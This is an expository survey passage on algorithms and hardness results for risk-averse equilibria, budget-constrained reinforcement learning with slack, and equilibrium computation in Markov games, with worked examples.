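The algorithms for smooth equilibria search exhaustively and need access to every player's payoffs. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, point out that nobody knows how players could find such an equilibrium in a decentralised way. They propose an equilibrium that combines noisy choice with risk aversion and that players can learn.

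In this model, a player is averse to the risk from her opponents' randomness but not from her own. Suppose an action gives Alice a payoff of 1 if Bob goes left and 0 if he goes right, and Bob tosses a fair coin. The action's expected payoff is 0.5, but under a standard formula for risk aversion with parameter τ = 2, Alice values it at only 0.28. She values it as if an adversary could shift Bob's probabilities against her, subject to a penalty that falls as τ rises.

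Risk aversion alone does not make equilibria easy to compute, and noise alone does so only in some games. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that a sufficient amount of both works in every finite game. With logit choice and a closely related measure of risk, their condition for two players reduces to

λ₁λ₂ ≤ τ₁τ₂,

whatever the payoffs are. The proof adds each player's imaginary adversary to the game as a participant. Under the condition, the enlarged game shares a convenient property with zero-sum games: if all participants follow simple no-regret learning rules, their average strategies form an equilibrium.

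Under this condition, precise players must be very risk-averse, so they guard against bad outcomes that their opponents may not intend to cause. Smooth equilibria guarantee each player the true expected payoff of her best smooth deviation, but here the players maximize a distorted payoff, and their true expected payoff may be lower.

As evidence that people behave this way, Mazumdar and colleagues report that parameters within the tractable range reproduce average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1 per cent. This is a weak test because the games are variants of matching pennies, where one probability per player describes average play, and the model has two adjustable parameters per player. Predicting play in new games with parameters fixed in advance would be more convincing.

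Mazumdar and colleagues also extended the result to games with a fixed number of successive moves. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) covers two-player games without a fixed end, if the players discount future payoffs heavily enough. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) uses a different learning method, and *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) replaces the full table of situations with a compact approximation.

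*Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* assumes the opposite, that players are optimistic. A shop can learn from past sales how uncertain its profit is at each price. But it never sees what another price would have earned on the same day, so it cannot tell whether surprises at different prices tend to occur together. An optimistic player assumes the pattern that makes her best option look most valuable. If the uncertainty about each action is uniform over a range of width 1, the resulting choice rule handles duplicates better. In the travel example, the traveller takes the train 55 per cent of the time with one bus and 11 per cent with 100, and never less than 10 per cent however many buses there are.

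If the range of uncertainty is at least σn/(1 − σ) wide, the rule produces only σ-smooth strategies. The paper concludes that these equilibria can be approximated in polynomial time, as smooth equilibria can. That conclusion seems too strong, because the definition of a strong equilibrium also includes a condition on the players' incentives, and their optimism changes those incentives. The uncertainty must also be very large. For n = 100 and σ = 0.1, its range must be at least 11 times as wide as the range of payoffs, and the required width grows in proportion to n. The paper's own algorithm for computing these equilibria avoids the exhaustive search, but it is guaranteed to converge only in games that satisfy additional stability conditions.

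## Planning with budgets that may be slightly exceeded, 2004 to 2026

Even when a planner has no other players to anticipate, a limit on time, fuel or money can make it hard to find the best sequence of decisions. Suppose a courier leaves a depot and wants to reach as many customers as possible by their individual deadlines. This problem is NP-hard. In 2004, Nikhil Bansal, Avrim Blum, Shuchi Chawla and Adam Meyerson gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a route reaching at least a fraction of order 1/log n of the optimal number, where n is the number of customers. If the courier may exceed each deadline by a factor of 1 + ε, the fraction improves to order 1/log(1/ε), which does not depend on n.

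### Customers reached just in time

The logarithm comes from grouping the customers on an optimal route by the fraction of their allowed time that has passed when the courier arrives. For ε = 0.1, the cut-offs are 1/1.1, 1/1.1², 1/1.1⁴ and 1/1.1⁸, or about 91, 83, 68 and 47 per cent. This makes five groups, so at least one contains at least a fifth of the customers. It is then enough to find a route for each group that reaches a constant share of its customers, and to keep the best of the five.

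In the group between 68 and 83 per cent, the optimal route reaches all customers with deadlines between 100 and 121 minutes by minute 100, before the earliest of these deadlines. The algorithm can therefore ignore their individual deadlines and look for a path of limited length through as many of these customers as possible, a problem with a known constant-factor approximation. It treats other ranges of deadlines in the same way and joins the paths.

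Only the last group needs the slack. If the optimal route reaches a customer at 95 per cent of the allowed time, a path that ignores the differences between similar deadlines may arrive up to 10 per cent late. The slack lets customers reached just before their deadlines share a single group instead of being split into ever narrower ones, so halving ε adds only about one more group.

### A budget that must hold at every moment

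The courier knows all travel times in advance, whereas a Markov decision process models planning when the results of actions are uncertain. At each of H steps, the planner observes the current state and chooses an action, which earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. A policy specifies what to do in every situation, and its value is the expected total reward. Dynamic programming finds the best policy in polynomial time by working backwards from the last step.

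McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave each action a cost as well and required the total never to exceed a budget B. With probability 1,

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_t ≤ B for every t from 1 to H.

An anytime constraint requires the total cost so far to stay within the budget at every step. For a car, the cost is the fuel used and the budget is the capacity of the tank. Refuelling has a negative cost, so a route could end within the budget and still be impossible because the tank would run dry on the way.

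Most earlier work limited the expected cost instead. Suppose the budget is 10 and the first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, whatever the planner does. The second step offers a reward of 100 for a cost of 10. A planner who tracks spending accepts only if the first step was free, and earns 50 on average. If only the expected cost has to stay within 10, the planner can decide by a coin toss, but the total cost is then 20 with probability 1/4. A planner who ignores past spending can never safely accept, and so earns nothing.

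### Two budgets and the partition problem

Finding the best policy under one budget is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, since each step can be a choice to pack or leave one item. Under two budgets, finding any policy that stays within both is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu prove this by reduction from the partition problem, which is also used to prove the 3/2 barrier in bin packing.

For example, a planner might have to charge the numbers 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, one at a time, to two accounts with budgets of 15 each. The numbers add up to 30, so if one account ends below 15, the other exceeds its budget. Any permitted policy therefore splits the numbers into two groups with equal sums. Random choices don't help, because the budgets must hold with certainty, so every possible outcome would have to be a valid split.

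This also rules out an ordinary approximation algorithm, because even a policy with a tiny fraction of the optimal value would have to respect both budgets, and finding one is NP-hard. Slack can also create a solution where none existed. The numbers 3, 5, 6, 8 and 8 cannot be split into two groups with equal sums, but they fit into two budgets of 16, just as they fit into two bins of that size.

### Rounding what has been spent

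A planner can handle a budget by treating the total spent so far as part of the state and forbidding any action that might exceed the budget. The difficulty is the number of possible totals, which can double at every step. McMahan and Zhu reduce it by rounding, much as Hochbaum and Shmoys did with item sizes:

1. Choose a unit ℓ = εB/H.
2. Round every cost down to a multiple of ℓ, and add the rounded total to the state.
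3. Find the best policy whose rounded total never exceeds B.
4. Keep track of the rounded total while carrying out the policy.

If no cost is negative, there are at most H/ε + 1 rounded totals, or 1,001 for 100 steps and ε = 0.1. Each rounding removes less than ℓ, so the true total exceeds the rounded one by less than Hℓ = εB. The true total therefore stays below (1 + ε)B at every moment.

Rounding down never increases the amount of budget a policy appears to use, so every policy that respects the true budget is still available in step 3. The chosen policy therefore has at least as high a value as the best policy under the original budget. This is a resource augmentation guarantee with s = 1 + ε and c = 1.

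Suppose a drone can make or skip each of three deliveries. The operator has budgeted 10 units of battery and has some more in reserve. The second delivery is equally likely to be windy or calm, and the operator learns which it was before deciding on the third.

| Delivery | Reward | True cost | Rounded cost, ℓ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Second | 5 | 1.9 in calm, 4.9 in wind | 1 or 4 |
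| Third | 6 | 3.9 | 3 |

With a budget of 10 units, the best policy makes the first two deliveries and adds the third only in calm weather. It earns 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 on average and uses at most 9.7 units. For ε = 0.3, the rounding unit is ℓ = 0.3 × 10/3 = 1. The rounded total for all three deliveries is at most 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 units, so the algorithm always makes all three and earns 15. In wind, they actually use 12.7 units, which is within the permitted 13.

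The rounding also merges states. Making only the second delivery in wind costs 4.9, and making the first two in calm costs 5.8, but both have a rounded total of 4. With only three steps this saves little, but there are never more than 11 rounded totals, however many different costs the deliveries have.

If the drone has no reserve, the operator can run the same algorithm with a budget of 7, so that the total stays within 10 even with an overrun of 3. In this example, the algorithm then finds the optimal policy, with a value of 12. In general, it guarantees only the optimal value for the smaller budget, which is 8 here and can be zero in other cases, such as when the only rewarding action needs the full budget.

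### Where rounding fails

The planner must track a separate rounded total for each budget. With 1,001 possible totals per budget, two budgets give about a million combinations and three give about a billion. The method therefore runs in polynomial time only when the number of budgets is fixed.

Costs must also not be too large compared with the budget. McMahan and Zhu proved that, if some costs are negative, the problem can remain NP-hard even with slack. Suppose the costs are whole numbers in the billions, some positive and some negative, and the budget is 1. Allowing a 10 per cent overrun then makes no difference, because a whole-number total cannot fall between 1 and 1.1. This difficulty does not arise for a car, because no stretch of road between two petrol stations can use more than a full tank.

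### Tests on random knapsacks

McMahan and Zhu tested the algorithm on problems with a single state, where each step offers one item with a reward and a cost drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. With ε = 0.1, the rounded method took about 2 seconds for 100 steps, and its running time grew roughly with the cube of the number of steps. With ε = 1, which permits twice the budget, the longest run took 0.0008 seconds.

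The timing tests of the rounded method used a budget of 100. No item costs more than 1, so 100 items cannot exceed the budget. The tests measure the work of tracking many totals, but no difficult choices depend on the result.

A second test used budgets of 0.1 and 10, with 10 to 50 steps and ten random problems for each length. It compared the policy that may exceed the budget by 10 per cent with the one that plans for a smaller budget and never overruns. The two policies' values were close even in the problem where they differed most. The optimum lies between these values, so the policy that never overruns was nearly optimal. McMahan and Zhu infer that the other policy hardly exceeded the budget, but they did not measure the overrun, and a policy can overspend without earning much more. The problems are knapsacks with no uncertain events, so they don't test how well the method works with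 many states.

### One budget can be met exactly

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) shows that a single budget does not need slack, by giving an approximation scheme that respects the budget exactly and loses only a little value. The scheme handles one constraint, which can be a limit on the expected total cost, a limit that the final total must meet with certainty, or an anytime constraint.

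The policies are deterministic, meaning that they never choose actions at random. This matters for a self-driving car, which should not change lanes at random. It also makes the expected-cost constraint harder to handle. If an action earns 10 at a cost of 2 and the expected cost may be at most 1, a policy that takes the action with probability 1/2 earns 5 on average, while a deterministic policy cannot take the action and earns nothing. Linear programming finds the best randomised policy in polynomial time, but whether a good deterministic policy could also be found in polynomial time had been open for nearly 25 years.

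The scheme swaps the roles of cost and value. For each target value, it finds the policy with the lowest cost that reaches the target, then picks the highest target whose cost is within the budget. In the drone example, reaching a value of 12 takes at least 9.7 units in the worst case and reaching 15 takes 12.7, so a budget of 10 units gives a value of 12. The algorithm rounds the target values instead of the costs, so rounding errors reduce the value but cannot make the policy exceed the budget.

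To reach a target, the planner assigns a target to each possible next state, and these must average to the amount still needed after the current action. Suppose a policy has to earn 12 and the current action earns 4, so the remaining targets must average 8. If calm and wind are equally likely, the targets could be 11 in calm and 5 in wind. With many possible next states, choosing the best targets is a knapsack problem. The algorithm goes through the next states one at a time and rounds the running total.

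This method does not extend to two budgets, or to even one chance constraint, which limits the probability of exceeding a budget. In both cases, finding any permitted policy is NP-hard.

### Different kinds of budget at once

These remaining cases become tractable when budgets may be slightly exceeded. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of constraints of different types, provided the costs are not too large. The policies it finds achieve at least the optimal value under the original limits and exceed each limit by at most ε. For a chance constraint that allows a probability δ of exceeding the budget, the probability of exceeding it by more than ε is at most δ + ε. These were the first polynomial-time guarantees for chance constraints, which researchers had studied for over a decade.

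The lay summary of *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a self-driving car that must never run out of fuel, must keep its expected carbon dioxide emissions below a limit, and must have only a small risk of excessive wear.

Because the limit is on expected emissions, a route with high emissions in heavy traffic may be acceptable if emissions are low otherwise. The algorithm therefore divides the remaining budget among the possible next states instead of only tracking past emissions. If 10 units remain, the next action emits 2, and heavy and light traffic are equally likely, it could allow 12 units in heavy traffic and 4 in light traffic, since 2 + 12/2 + 4/2 = 10. Rounding keeps the number of possible divisions manageable, and the slack in the limits covers the rounding errors. If the states form a continuous range, such as positions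 on a road, the algorithm also loses up to ε in value.

### Several players with budgets

In a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, several players choose actions at each step, and their joint choice determines everyone's rewards and the probability of each possible next state. McMahan (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time*, gives each player a budget that they must never exceed at any point in the game. In an anytime-constrained equilibrium, all players stay within the budgets, and no player can gain by deviating within them.

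This definition assumes that players will not break one another's budgets. Suppose two robots can each use a narrow corridor, but if both enter, the delay drains the first robot's battery. The second robot might gain by entering anyway, but that deviation does not count because it would break the first robot's budget.

The main results are for coarse correlated equilibria, in which a mediator coordinates the players. Such an equilibrium exists whenever some joint policy respects all the budgets. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard even for two players in a zero-sum game with one state and two joint actions. The partition example applies again, with each player owning one of the two accounts. For the numbers 3, 5, 6, 8 and 8, there is no equilibrium with budgets of 15, but there is one with budgets of 16. Slack can therefore help an equilibrium to exist as well as make it easier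 to compute.

The algorithm adds every player's rounded spending to the state and removes dead ends. A joint action is safe only if every state it can lead to is safe, and a state is safe if it has at least one safe joint action. The algorithm then works backwards and solves a linear program in each safe state. A mediator is useful because the safe actions of one player depend on those of the others. In the corridor, either robot can safely enter alone, but both might enter if they randomise independently.

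The result is an equilibrium at every point of the game that the players can reach within their budgets, with each budget exceeded by at most a small amount. The running time is polynomial for a fixed number of players if no cost is far larger than the budgets. Unlike the guarantee for a single planner, this one does not ensure payoffs as high as those of the best equilibrium under the original budgets. The definition also covers Nash equilibria, but a looser budget does not make those easy to find, because a game with one state, one step and no costs is an ordinary game, for which finding one is PPAD-hard.

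The bound on the overrun also requires a limited number of steps, because rounding errors could otherwise accumulate indefinitely. Energy games have no final step, and players try to keep a running total from falling below zero. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is one that remains an equilibrium after every possible history. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether an energy game has such an equilibrium with payoffs in a given range.

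### Hidden information

If a problem is hard without a budget, loosening a budget cannot make it easy in general, because an unlimited budget is the same as no budget constraint. Hidden information is one source of such difficulty. In a partially observed decision process, the planner receives only clues about the state, such as readings from a faulty sensor, and the best action may depend on everything observed so far.

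*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates how quickly the number of histories and policies grows. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are about a million histories of length 10, and a planner can choose among about 10^105,217 deterministic policies for ten steps. Finding the best policy for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. If the number of steps is unlimited and later rewards are not discounted, no algorithm can solve the problem in general, even approximately.

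Planning is harder still for a team whose members share a goal but make different observations. With two or more members, the problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, even if P = NP. If all members share every observation as it arrives, the added difficulty disappears because they can plan as one person. The problem is also easier, though still NP-complete, if each member fully observes their own part of the system, their actions do not affect the other parts, and only the rewards depend on everyone.

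An opponent's strategy can also be hidden information. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, consider opponents who respond only to the current state and the last K steps. A player facing one known opponent of this kind also needs to remember only the last K steps, because they can be included in the state of an ordinary decision process. If the opponent is drawn at random from several known types, the player may have to remember early moves indefinitely, because they may contain clues about the type. Zhu and Lin show that the best response is hard to compute in this case.

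### Equilibria that depend only on the state

A stationary strategy depends only on the current state. Every stochastic game with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies, but computing one is PPAD-hard even with a single state.

Tolerating small losses helps less here than in ordinary games, where it allows a quasi-polynomial algorithm for any fixed ε. According to Garrido-Merchán, finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard for some fixed ε and a fixed discount factor, even when two players take turns. Linear programming easily finds coarse correlated equilibria in ordinary games, but stationary ones are also hard to compute here if a further conjecture about PPAD holds.

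Allowing strategies to change over time does make the problem tractable. A learning algorithm can then find a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, but the players need a shared source of random numbers to play it. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) showed that this requirement is hard to avoid. If players learn independently over many rounds of a game and end up with no regret, the policies from those rounds form a list, and picking one entry at random gives a coarse correlated equilibrium. Unless PPAD-hard problems have an efficient randomised algorithm, no polynomial-time method can produce such a list for every three-player game, even with full knowledge of the game and control of all the players.

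The proof uses a game that repeats a hard one-shot game many times. A player can work out from the others' past moves which entry of a short list they are following, and deviate by responding to it. If this deviation is not profitable, the players must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game at some point, so one could be found from the list.

Discounting makes the problem somewhat easier because distant rewards hardly matter. If rewards are at most 1 per step and each step counts 10 per cent less than the one before, everything after the first 66 steps is worth less than 0.01 in total. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, used this to design a quasi-polynomial-time method for independent learners. For H steps and an error of ε, it needs about (1/ε)^(H + 1/3) rounds of play, up to constant factors. With 66 steps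 and an error of 0.01, this is about 10^133 rounds, which is far from practical. They also proved that, for every fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can find such a short list of policies under Rubinstein's hypothesis for PPAD if the permitted error shrinks like a suitable inverse power of the game's size.
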